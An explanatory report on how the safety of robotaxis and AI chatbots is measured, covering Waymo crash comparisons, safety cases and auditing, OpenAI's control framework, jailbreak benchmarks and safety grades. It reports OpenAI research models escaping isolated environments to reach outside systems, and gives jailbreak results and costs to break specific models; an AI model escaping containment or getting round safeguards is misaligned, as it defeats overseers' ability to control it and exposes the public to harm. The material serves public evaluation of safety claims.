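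The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports that Waymo and other companies filed on crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. They also excluded two reports that had too little detail to classify, which left 736 crashes.

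They then read the narrative of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. They counted any crash with an airbag deployment as reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they judged a police report unlikely. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which makes the automated cars look worse.

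The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers classified the crashes. Waymo's rate would be 88 percent lower than the human rate if they counted only the 25 definite cases, and 83 percent higher if they counted all 372 driverless crashes. Waymo would match human drivers if the researchers had wrongly rejected 45 percent of the crashes they coded "no" (139 of 308). This seems unlikely, because when they checked the reports of all companies' crashes, they found signs of police involvement in 16 percent of the "no" cases, compared with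 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 68 percent of the "yes" cases.

Results for individual cities vary much more. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates 76 percent lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. (The paper has 3 percent for Austin, apparently because of rounding.) The Austin figure is based on 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with about 1.9 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With one crash fewer, the rate would have been 48 percent lower than that of human drivers. The Austin figure is therefore weak evidence that the cars crash more often than people there, just as "100 percent fewer" in Atlanta is weak evidence that they crash less often.

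The study is less independent of Waymo than a crash test in the institute's own laboratory would be. Waymo wrote the narratives and supplied the mileage, and two of the researchers had earlier worked with Waymo staff to write a checklist for such studies. But the researchers did the coding and chose the benchmark themselves.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

The 68 percent figure is based on 64 reportable crashes, most of which injured nobody, while Waymo's 95 percent figure covers only deaths and incapacitating injuries. For injury crashes, the results are nearly the same, with 81 percent fewer in the study by Teoh and colleagues and 82 percent fewer in Waymo's report. Waymo's record also covers a different period, running to June 2026, and more than five times the distance.

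The estimates differ more in San Francisco, where the IIHS figures imply about 75 percent fewer injury crashes and Waymo reports 90 percent fewer. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers in the whole urban area, which includes Oakland, although Waymo then operated mainly in the city itself. Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the places where its cars drive most, because denser areas usually have more crashes. It also raises the injury benchmark to allow for unreported crashes.

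Without that second correction, the two benchmarks are the same in Phoenix, at 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, and almost the same in Los Angeles, at 1.69 for Waymo and 1.73 for IIHS. In San Francisco, however, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as IIHS's (4.56 against 1.27). Some difference is reasonable, because driving in central San Francisco is probably riskier than driving in the suburbs, but this is a very large adjustment.

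An inflated San Francisco benchmark would change the headline result only modestly. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected serious crashes. If Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes there were also 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall to about 34. Three crashes instead of 34 is still a reduction of 91 percent.

Another reason the IIHS benchmark may be too low in San Francisco is that California's police data systematically omit many crashes that cause only property damage, as Waymo (2025) states in its release notes. This would make human drivers look safer in the IIHS comparison. The omissions can't fully explain the low benchmark, though, because the human rate in Los Angeles, also in California, is 4.01 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.40 in San Francisco.

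### Is the comparison with human drivers fair?

**Under-reporting.** Waymo uses a federal estimate that about a third of human drivers' injury crashes never reach the police. Without a correction for this, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities and that it cannot easily put a confidence interval on the correction. It does not correct the human rate of serious crashes, so any unreported ones would make the 95 percent figure too low.

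Minor crashes are harder to compare. Since June 2025, companies have had to report crashes with no injuries and damage of $1,000 or less only in certain cases, such as when the automated car struck the other vehicle. No crash records for human drivers follow this rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing rates for property damage.

Waymo's adjustment accounts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, because its data on human mileage are annual averages. It therefore cannot allow for the higher crash rates late at night, which could make Waymo look worse against human drivers if its cars do more of their driving then. Driving on slower roads may make Waymo look better. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 percent of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes (the limit was unknown for nearly a quarter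 of the human drivers' crashes). Comparing drivers in the same neighbourhoods should remove some of this difference, but Waymo's cars may still use quieter streets within them.

**Empty vehicles.** A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81 percent of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied cars. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes. This is good reason to think that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction. Having fewer people at risk also benefits the public, unless empty robotaxis add a lot of traffic. But a passenger's risk depends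 on the rate for occupied cars, and Waymo does not publish the separate mileage needed to calculate it.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too little on motorways for a separate comparison and plans to publish one when it has enough data. Until then, passengers cannot assume that the 95 percent figure applies to any part of their journey on a motorway.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and IIHS wants regulators to make such reporting compulsory. Waymo points to its peer-reviewed methods and downloadable data, but outsiders can't use them to check how far the cars drove. Still, overstating the distance by 10 percent would barely change the result. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about nineteenfold for human drivers to have had only 3 serious crashes over the true distance.

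## Building the full argument and having it checked

A developer has to decide whether to release a new system before it has a crash record. At that point the developer has mainly test results, and no single result can establish that the system is safe. Two stickers could make the road-sign model from earlier misread a stop sign about 3 percent of the time. The danger depends on how often people put stickers on signs, whether the car also has a map of stop signs, and what the car does at a junction when it has missed a sign. A model that failed only 0.3 percent of the time could be more dangerous in a car that relied on it alone.

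Developers can combine such considerations in a safety case. Safety standards and regulations already require one in industries such as nuclear energy, air-traffic control and medical devices. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to "a given context", so a case for a car in Phoenix does not cover the same car in a Norwegian winter.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

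Engineers start a safety case with the main claim, such as "the car responds safely to stop signs". They split it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test report. They also write down the context and assumptions that the argument depends on. Many engineers draw the argument as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format that lets a reviewer see which evidence is meant to support which claim.

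AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such a case for a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply it to a program that finds stop signs in a car's video. The method has six stages:

1. Scoping. Engineers work out what the car needs from the detector. They can start with how many stop signs a careful and competent driver would miss, then allow for how many signs the car passes, how many pictures it takes of each and how far away it must begin to brake. In the example, the detector must find stop signs on the car's route in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres of a sign. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place real ones within 1.2 metres of their true position.
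2. Requirements for the model. The team translates these needs into something machine-learning developers can measure. Here it is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it locates them. The model must keep this score in rain, fog, glare and unusual light, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.
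3. Data. The team justifies its choice of pictures. They should be relevant to the roads in question, cover the conditions the car will meet, have accurate labels and include enough of the rare cases.
4. Training. Developers choose a learning method and use the data to produce a model that should meet the requirements.
5. Verification. Testers check the model on pictures that it did not train on.
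6. Deployment. Engineers install the model and check that the car still meets its safety requirements with the model in place.

The team goes back one or more stages when something fails. If the model does badly in fog, for example, the developers may need to collect more foggy pictures.

The first-stage numbers make sense only alongside the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a detector just inside the 1 percent limit would report a phantom stop sign about every ten seconds, so the car has to ignore isolated detections. The 95 percent requirement is also ambiguous. If it applies to each sign separately, a car approaching at 30 miles per hour gets about 60 frames within 80 metres and should detect the sign in about 57 of them. But if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could pass while missing one sign in 20 in every frame. If the car passes 2,000 signs in 10,000 miles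 and is allowed to miss only one, that detector would miss 100.

### Where robustness evidence enters

AMLAS sets robustness requirements in its second stage and tests against them in its fifth. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions to vary, each with three or four levels. Changing one condition at a time would require 15 sets of pictures beyond the ordinary set, but would miss failures that occur only when conditions combine, such as fog and glare. Covering every combination would require 1,728 sets.

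The list omits snow, which is reasonable only if the car will never drive in it. It also omits an attacker, and hiding a random 10 percent of a sign is no substitute for one. A developer could add an attack test or certificates to cover a stated attacker.

The case also depends on an explicit assumption that the earlier analysis of the whole car identified the right requirements for the detector. Even a flawless safety case for the image model would not have covered the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

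*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector, the learned part of an emergency braking system for country roads. It includes all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes. The developers built and tested the system in a simulator and stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The argument may be sound for the simulated roads, but quoting only the title would badly mislead the public.

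### How much confidence a case deserves

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) separates three sources of uncertainty about a system. The environment is complex and unpredictable, sensors observe it imperfectly, and the system may interpret the observations wrongly. For example, a car can miss a road sign because of a fallen branch, a dirty lens or a badly trained network. The safety argument is also uncertain, because its evidence may be incomplete or its reasoning faulty.

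Numbers can express only some of this. Burton and Herd use a scale of uncertainty on which a confidence interval, such as the range of 2 to 4 percent for the road-sign model, sits near the bottom. It is harder to judge whether the photographs behind that range represent real roads, and experts can give at best subjective probabilities. At the top of the scale, people don't understand the situation well enough to give any reliable number. Burton and Herd conclude that a good case needs both measurements and reasoning in words, and that developers should keep revising the case after release.

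In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to attach a probability to a safety case for an advanced general-purpose AI model, whereas AMLAS was designed mainly for narrower components such as image classifiers. The main claim was that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This rested on the claims that the model would not make conventional cyberattacks more dangerous, even without safeguards, and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

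Confidence in such a claim is different from the risk it describes. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun all day and is right on 19 out of 20 such days, 95 percent confidence in the prediction is justified. Likewise, a developer can claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all, with little confidence in the argument, or claim only that the chance of serious damage is below some limit, with more confidence. The public needs to know both the claim and the confidence, since a company could otherwise make a more impressive claim by relying on a weaker argument.

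Engineers of car electronics and aircraft software can follow standards that specify how much checking a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough. Many of the probabilities also concern future events, such as what criminals will manage to do with the model.

To make these estimates less dependent on individual opinion, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, compare their reasons and revise. They replaced the experts with language models. Others can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, but several models may make the same mistakes, so getting the same answer again is weak evidence that it is right.

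### When several strong steps make a weak conclusion

Suppose a conclusion depends on seven steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all seven are correct is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

or 70 percent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 5 percent make 35 percent, which leaves at least 65 percent confidence.

| Confidence in each of seven steps | Multiplying | Adding up the doubts |
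|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | At least 30% |
| 95% | 70% | At least 65% |
| 99% | 93% | At least 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | At least 95% |

The last row shows the result Barrett and colleagues report for a small fragment of their cyber case. They think developers would find it very hard to justify 99.3 percent confidence in each part. A complete case would be harder still, because 50 independent steps at 99.3 percent each would bring the overall confidence back down to about 70 percent.

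Multiplying the confidences is wrong if the steps share a weakness. All seven might depend on the assumption that the test pictures resemble real roads, and otherwise be certain. They would then all hold or all fail, and the confidence in the conclusion would be 95 percent. If no two steps could fail together, it would be 65 percent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100 percent gives a valid lower limit in either case, provided the individual estimates are right.

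Multiplying confidence levels is also wrong when the developer has several arguments for the same claim and only one needs to succeed. Two independent arguments that each deserve 90 percent confidence give 99 percent together, because the chance that both fail is 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). But if both rely on an assumption that is 95 percent certain, the combined confidence cannot exceed 95 percent, however many more arguments the developer adds that rely on the same assumption.

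A correct figure of 70 percent means that the argument has a 30 percent chance of containing a faulty step, not that the system has a 30 percent chance of causing harm. The system might still be safe for reasons that the developer has not established. A newspaper could easily confuse these two probabilities, so a company has good reason to explain the weakest steps and not just publish the percentage.

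Barrett and colleagues advise tailoring reports on confidence to the audience. They recommend pictures over text wherever possible for executives who decide on a release, because those executives may have little technical background. A diagram that marks the doubtful steps in the argument would show an executive where more work is needed. A version for the public would need fewer steps, but the company should not shorten it by dropping the doubtful ones.

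### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

Critics of safety cases worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The people writing a case start with the conclusion that the system is safe, and they usually work for a company that wants to release it. For example, a team that has spent a year collecting pictures of stop signs may not look very hard for ways in which the pictures are unrepresentative.

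One remedy is to have the writers record specific reasons why their argument might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. A defeater for the stop-sign case might be "the test set has hardly any signs with graffiti". The team can show that the defeater is mistaken, improve the detector, narrow the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing defeaters by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve.

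A team that writes its own list of doubts can still choose ones it knows how to answer, so Barrett and colleagues also want outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws in the case. This seems sensible, though the recommendation isn't based on an experiment comparing cases with and without such challengers. It works only if the challengers see enough of the evidence and somebody can delay the release when they find a serious flaw.

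### Who can check

An outside auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what they can access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only use the system and look at its outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding information, such as code, training data and the company's own test results. An auditor would need outside-the-box access to judge most of the stop-sign case, because the first four stages of AMLAS take place before there is a finished model to test.

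| Who checks | Main advantage | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete access to the system and its staff | It wants to release the product |
| An auditor the company pays | Experience of other companies' systems | The client may choose what the auditor examines |
| A regulator | Can have legal power to demand evidence | May lack expertise or become involved late |
| A publicly funded body | Does not depend on companies for income | Needs a legal right to their data |
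| Outside researchers | Can choose their own questions | Often see only what is public |

In the United States, the aviation regulator usually gets involved early in a system's development and the road-safety regulator near the end, according to the National Academies report. In Europe, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately robust. A provider that breaks its obligations may face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Owotogbe and colleagues. But the Act alone does not specify how an auditor should judge robustness.

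Standards for auditors would make it harder for a company to find a lenient auditor. OpenAI has announced support for a California bill on such standards (AB 1405) and another on infrastructure for independent safety assessments (SB 813).

### A public body that publishes results

The National Academies committee proposed in 2025 that a publicly funded, independent body regularly publish analyses of how safe these systems are, as similar bodies do with crash-test results for cars. Developers would have to report crashes and near misses caused by a system misinterpreting its surroundings, as American aviation already does with its incidents. Experts would keep changing and randomising the test scenarios, both to include recent failures and to stop developers from designing a system to pass one particular test. The committee also wants detailed simulations, because no test track can reproduce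 enough situations.

This could make the public less dependent on the figures that robotaxi companies choose to publish, and comparable tests would let people compare companies. But a rule limited to misinterpretation by the system might not cover a human mistake like the one in Austin. Requiring reports of dangerous events whatever their cause would avoid arguments about whether the software was to blame.

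The committee also wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. The two proposals complement each other because a safety case can support the first release and incident reports can show where the case was wrong.

### What a robustness audit should include

A robustness test shows how a system behaved under particular conditions. An auditor has to judge whether all the evidence is good enough to support a stated claim. In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published 44 requirements for audits of this kind, in 16 categories. They derived 43 of them from 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81 percent of the 5,504 ratings. Their comments led to the 44th requirement, which covers components and services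 from outside suppliers.

Practitioners rated the requirements as relevant and workable. Nobody has yet measured how well the requirements work in real audits, and people can agree on a checklist that misses something important.

For communication with the public, the most useful principle is that auditors should make the scope and limits of their judgement explicit, along with the basis for it. They should also consider when to revisit a conclusion, because new data, a new model or new operating conditions can make old evidence unrepresentative. A company that advertises its road-sign model as "independently audited" satisfies none of this. It could say instead:

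"An outside auditor agreed that version 4.2 meets our requirements for rain and fog. The auditor saw our test data but not the model's parameters, and did not examine attacks with stickers. We will ask for a new audit before we release version 5."

### How much of OpenAI's safety cases the public can see

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases after one of its research models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard. OpenAI was still writing a framework for safety cases at the time.

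OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out how the company controls its models during research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. A detailed summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that an internal advisory group may check the decisions at each stage and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders also test the most capable models before release.

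The public can read this general description, the initial guidelines and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains which models its legally required risk assessments cover. For its most advanced models, OpenAI publishes system cards with the results of capability and safety tests, and it discloses some incidents. However, it does not appear to have committed to publishing the safety cases. A system card shows how a model scored, but readers would need the safety case to see why OpenAI considered the scores good enough, what it assumed and which doubts remained.

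OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. Carrying out the order faster would have made little difference if most of that time was spent deciding whether to give it. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. A published safety case could show how reliable that detection is and what happens if it fails.

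*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases and support outside review. Some details would help attackers, so full publication may be unwise. But OpenAI could publish its main claims, assumptions, unresolved doubts and the reviewers' conclusions without explaining how to defeat its safeguards.

For now, the public has to rely partly on outsiders whom OpenAI lets in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four organisations that will examine its work from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers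 worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access is very narrow, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the people most likely to know about a problem from coming forward. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

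The assessments still have value despite the restrictions. NPR notes that outside evaluators have already made the public more aware of risks, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own reports on the July incident. But an assessor who sees only selected evidence can vouch only for that evidence. When the four organisations publish their findings, readers should check what each one asked to see and whether OpenAI refused.

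## Reducing results to grades and safety levels

Few people choosing a chatbot will read an auditor's report or a table of failure rates, so several organisations summarise the evidence as a grade. These organisations have to decide which failures to combine, where to set the boundaries between grades, and whether to judge systems against a fixed standard or against each other. These decisions can change a system's grade even if its behaviour stays the same.

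### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate is a set of tests from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics. It grades chatbots on how they respond to requests that invite harmful answers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe how version 1.0 works:

1. Contractors write prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, hate, privacy and specialised advice. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users with at most moderate technical knowledge.
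2. The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up questions.
3. Several language models judge whether each response violates MLCommons' guidelines, and people check a small share of these judgements.
4. MLCommons calculates the chatbot's score, which is the percentage of responses that violate the guidelines. Lower scores are better.
5. It divides this score by the score of a reference system and converts the ratio into one of five grades.

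MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts in each language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test so that developers cannot train a chatbot on its questions.

The percentages in the table come from the results page of a newer test, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

| Grade | Violating responses compared with the reference | Violating responses in the jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
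| Excellent | Fixed limit, whatever the reference does | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half as many | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | 46.3% or more |

The cut-offs imply that the reference system gave violating responses to about 15.4 percent of prompts. They apply to both scores on that page, one for plain prompts and one for prompts disguised by a jailbreak, but not to the grades from version 1.0, which used a different reference and different judges.

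A chatbot graded "Good" therefore gives a harmful response to somewhere between 1 in 13 and 1 in 4 of these prompts. The rate is far lower for someone who asks it for recipes, because every prompt in the test is deliberately hazardous. But a reader who sees only "Good" would probably not guess that the rate on the test could be as high as 1 in 4.

### Averages and cut-offs

Suppose one chatbot fails on 2 percent of prompts in each of 11 hazard categories and on 60 percent in a twelfth, suicide and self-harm. If every category has the same number of prompts, its overall failure rate is 6.8 percent, which is Very Good by the cut-offs in the table. Another chatbot fails on 8 percent of prompts in every category and gets the lower grade of Good. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, but readers would see the problem there only if they looked past the overall grade.

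The overall score also counts every violation equally. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* treats both financial advice without a disclaimer and help with making an indiscriminate weapon as violations. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future versions could replace the yes-or-no judgement with degrees of severity. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a similar approach for jailbreaks, rating each by how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to use.

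Cut-offs exaggerate small differences and conceal large ones. A chatbot that fails on 23.0 percent of prompts gets a different grade from one that fails on 23.2 percent but the same grade as one that fails on 7.8 percent. The jailbreak test used 1,200 plain prompts, so the 95 percent confidence interval for a failure rate near 23 percent extends about 2.4 percentage points either way. For a single hazard with 100 prompts, it extends about 8 points.

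These intervals account only for chance in the choice of prompts. Ghosh and colleagues think that mistakes by the judging models are the largest source of error, and they acknowledge that the resulting range can span several grades. They tuned the judges to miss few violations, so the judges wrongly flag many harmless responses. They think this matters less than it seems because the reference system's score contains the same bias, but that is true only if the judges make similar mistakes on both systems. The bias also affects the top grade, because its limit is fixed. If the judges wrongly flag more than one harmless response in a thousand, even a perfect chatbot cannot expect a grade of Excellent.

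### What happens to grades as chatbots improve

For version 1.0, MLCommons looked at systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters that anyone can download, and used the second-best score among them as the reference. As small systems improve, the reference will probably improve too, and other systems will have to improve to keep their grades.

If the reference's failure rate fell from 15.4 to 5 percent, a chatbot that failed on 7 percent of prompts would drop from Very Good to Good, and one that failed on 10 percent would drop from Good to Fair, although neither had changed. A moving standard keeps pressure on developers to improve, but nobody can compare this year's "Good" with last year's without knowing both references. If every developer were careless, some chatbots would still get a Good. MLCommons explains on its results page that a good grade means a system's risk is similar to or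 lower than the reference's, "not that it is risk free".

A fixed standard would keep its meaning, but almost every system might eventually pass it, and the grade would then no longer help anyone choose between them. MLCommons uses a fixed limit only for its Excellent grade, and set that limit well beyond what current systems achieve. No system has earned that grade in the published results of either test.

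Grades also go out of date. The English results for version 1.0 cover models from 2024, such as GPT-4o (Good) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Very Good), which developers have since replaced several times. The results still show how much a grade can depend on configuration, since Mistral Large got Good with an output filter and Fair without one.

### What the ordinary grade leaves out

In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 chatbots with plain prompts and then with the same prompts rewritten using known jailbreaks. With plain prompts, three chatbots were graded Very Good and none Excellent. With the jailbreaks, none was graded above Good. All 39 scores got worse, and 35 chatbots dropped in grade, 29 by one grade and six by two. The average share of violating responses rose from 20 to 40 percent.

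Five of the six chatbots that dropped two grades went from Good to Poor, so their rate of harmful responses at least doubled. A buyer who saw only the ordinary grade could not have identified them. A parent worried about how a chatbot would answer a distressed teenager may mainly need the ordinary grade for suicide and self-harm. A company that opens a chatbot to anonymous users also needs to know how it performs under attack.

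MLCommons summarises the difference as a "Resilience Gap", the drop in the percentage of safe responses under attack. On its own, this number can mislead too. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards, at 6 percentage points, but the worst results under attack, with 47 percent of responses in violation. The gap was small because the chatbots did badly on the plain prompts as well.

A single language model judged the responses in this test. On 921 examples rewritten with the jailbreaks, it missed 17.1 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of the harmless responses. If it flagged harmless responses that often for every chatbot, a flawless one would score about 30 percent and get a Fair. But at least two chatbots got a Good under attack, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of their harmless responses. Its error rate evidently varies between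 systems, so no single correction would fix all the scores.

The judge may also account for part of the measured drop. It flagged only 20 percent of all responses to the plain prompts, so its false-alarm rate there must have been below 29.7 percent. Some responses to disguised prompts may have counted as failures just because they were harder to judge. MLCommons warns that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

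However, the test may understate what a determined attacker could do. The score gives every jailbreak tactic equal weight, including one that had almost no effect, whereas an attacker would choose whichever tactic worked best. All but one of the tactics lowered at least one chatbot's safety score by more than 30 points. Goel and colleagues say the grades are not an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

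The test is a draft. Goel and colleagues planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026, but in June 2026 MLCommons' website still listed version 0.5. They did not name the chatbots, all of which were models that anyone can download.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, names the models it tests and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while the testers did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A dollar figure is easier to interpret than a grade such as "Fair", and it does not depend on how well other models do. But attacks get cheaper over time, so each estimate needs a date, and other attackers may be able to break a model that these testers did not.

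### Grading companies instead of products

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts reviewed nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. They gave each company a grade from A to F in every domain, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

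Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. No company scored above a D+ in that domain. Without it, Anthropic's average would rise to roughly a B−. Someone who thinks these long-term risks are remote might prefer that grade, while someone who thinks they matter most would want the domain to count for more. The overall grade depends on the institute's choice of domains and the reviewers' weights as well as the companies' behaviour.

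Letter grades also don't show how close a score is to a boundary. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores of 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. A C starts at 2.0 and a C+ at 2.3, so both companies get a C, although OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+ and Google DeepMind was only 0.01 above the cutoff for a C.

The same article warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. Product test results are part of the evidence, but so are whistleblower policies, governance and the companies' positions on legislation. A company with a C+ could therefore release a chatbot that does worse on AILuminate than one from a company with an F. Readers can easily miss this distinction. In a photo caption about the December 2025 edition, The Independent wrote that safety researchers had rated ChatGPT and Gemini, which are products rather than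 companies.

### When a higher level means a more dangerous model

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, describe how strictly the company protects a model against misuse and theft. Under earlier versions of its policy, a model that could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons needed ASL-3 protections instead of the usual ASL-2. Biological laboratories use a similar scale, with the strictest precautions, level 4, required for work with the deadliest germs.

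According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "ASL" originally referred to both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards. A complete rewrite in February 2026 further reduced the role of the safety levels. Anthropic still uses them to describe the protections around existing models, but it no longer sets a list of controls for each future level because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now describes the sort of argument a developer should make about the risk, an approach closer to a safety case. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

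A higher AI Safety Level (ASL) does not necessarily mean that a model is safer. An ASL-3 model has stronger protections than an ASL-2 model because it could do more harm without them. The level alone does not show whether the remaining risk is higher or lower than that of a weaker model with ordinary protections. *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*, a news article about the 2024 revision, describes the levels as a scale on which Anthropic grades its models, and ASL-2 as meeting baseline safety. A reader would naturally conclude from this description that an ASL-3 model is safer.

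Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses another numbered scale. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so they share a rating for chemical and biological capabilities. The card rates them CB-1, which is less severe than CB-2 and means that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Only vetted users get direct access to Mythos, which has the looser safeguards.

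| Rating | What it describes | What a higher rating means |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate grade | A chatbot's responses to hazardous prompts | Fewer harmful responses, usually relative to a reference |
| AI Safety Index grade | A company's practices | Reviewers judged the practices to be better |
| AI Safety Level | The protections around a model | Stricter protections, usually for a more dangerous model |
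| CB rating | What a model could help people make | More dangerous capabilities |

The word "threshold" causes similar confusion. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) introduced the news with "Anthropic says it has met an important safety threshold", which sounds like passing a test. But the threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves, and the policy treats reaching it as a source of danger. The article explains this, but people who read only the headline and the line beneath it would miss the explanation. "Anthropic has reached a danger threshold" would have been clearer.

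Companies also have a reason to choose a low rating when a higher one would trigger obligations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the company's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have required costly safeguards or even a pause. This reluctance could have misled the public about the risk. The incentive is stronger when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds required more subjective judgements than it would like.

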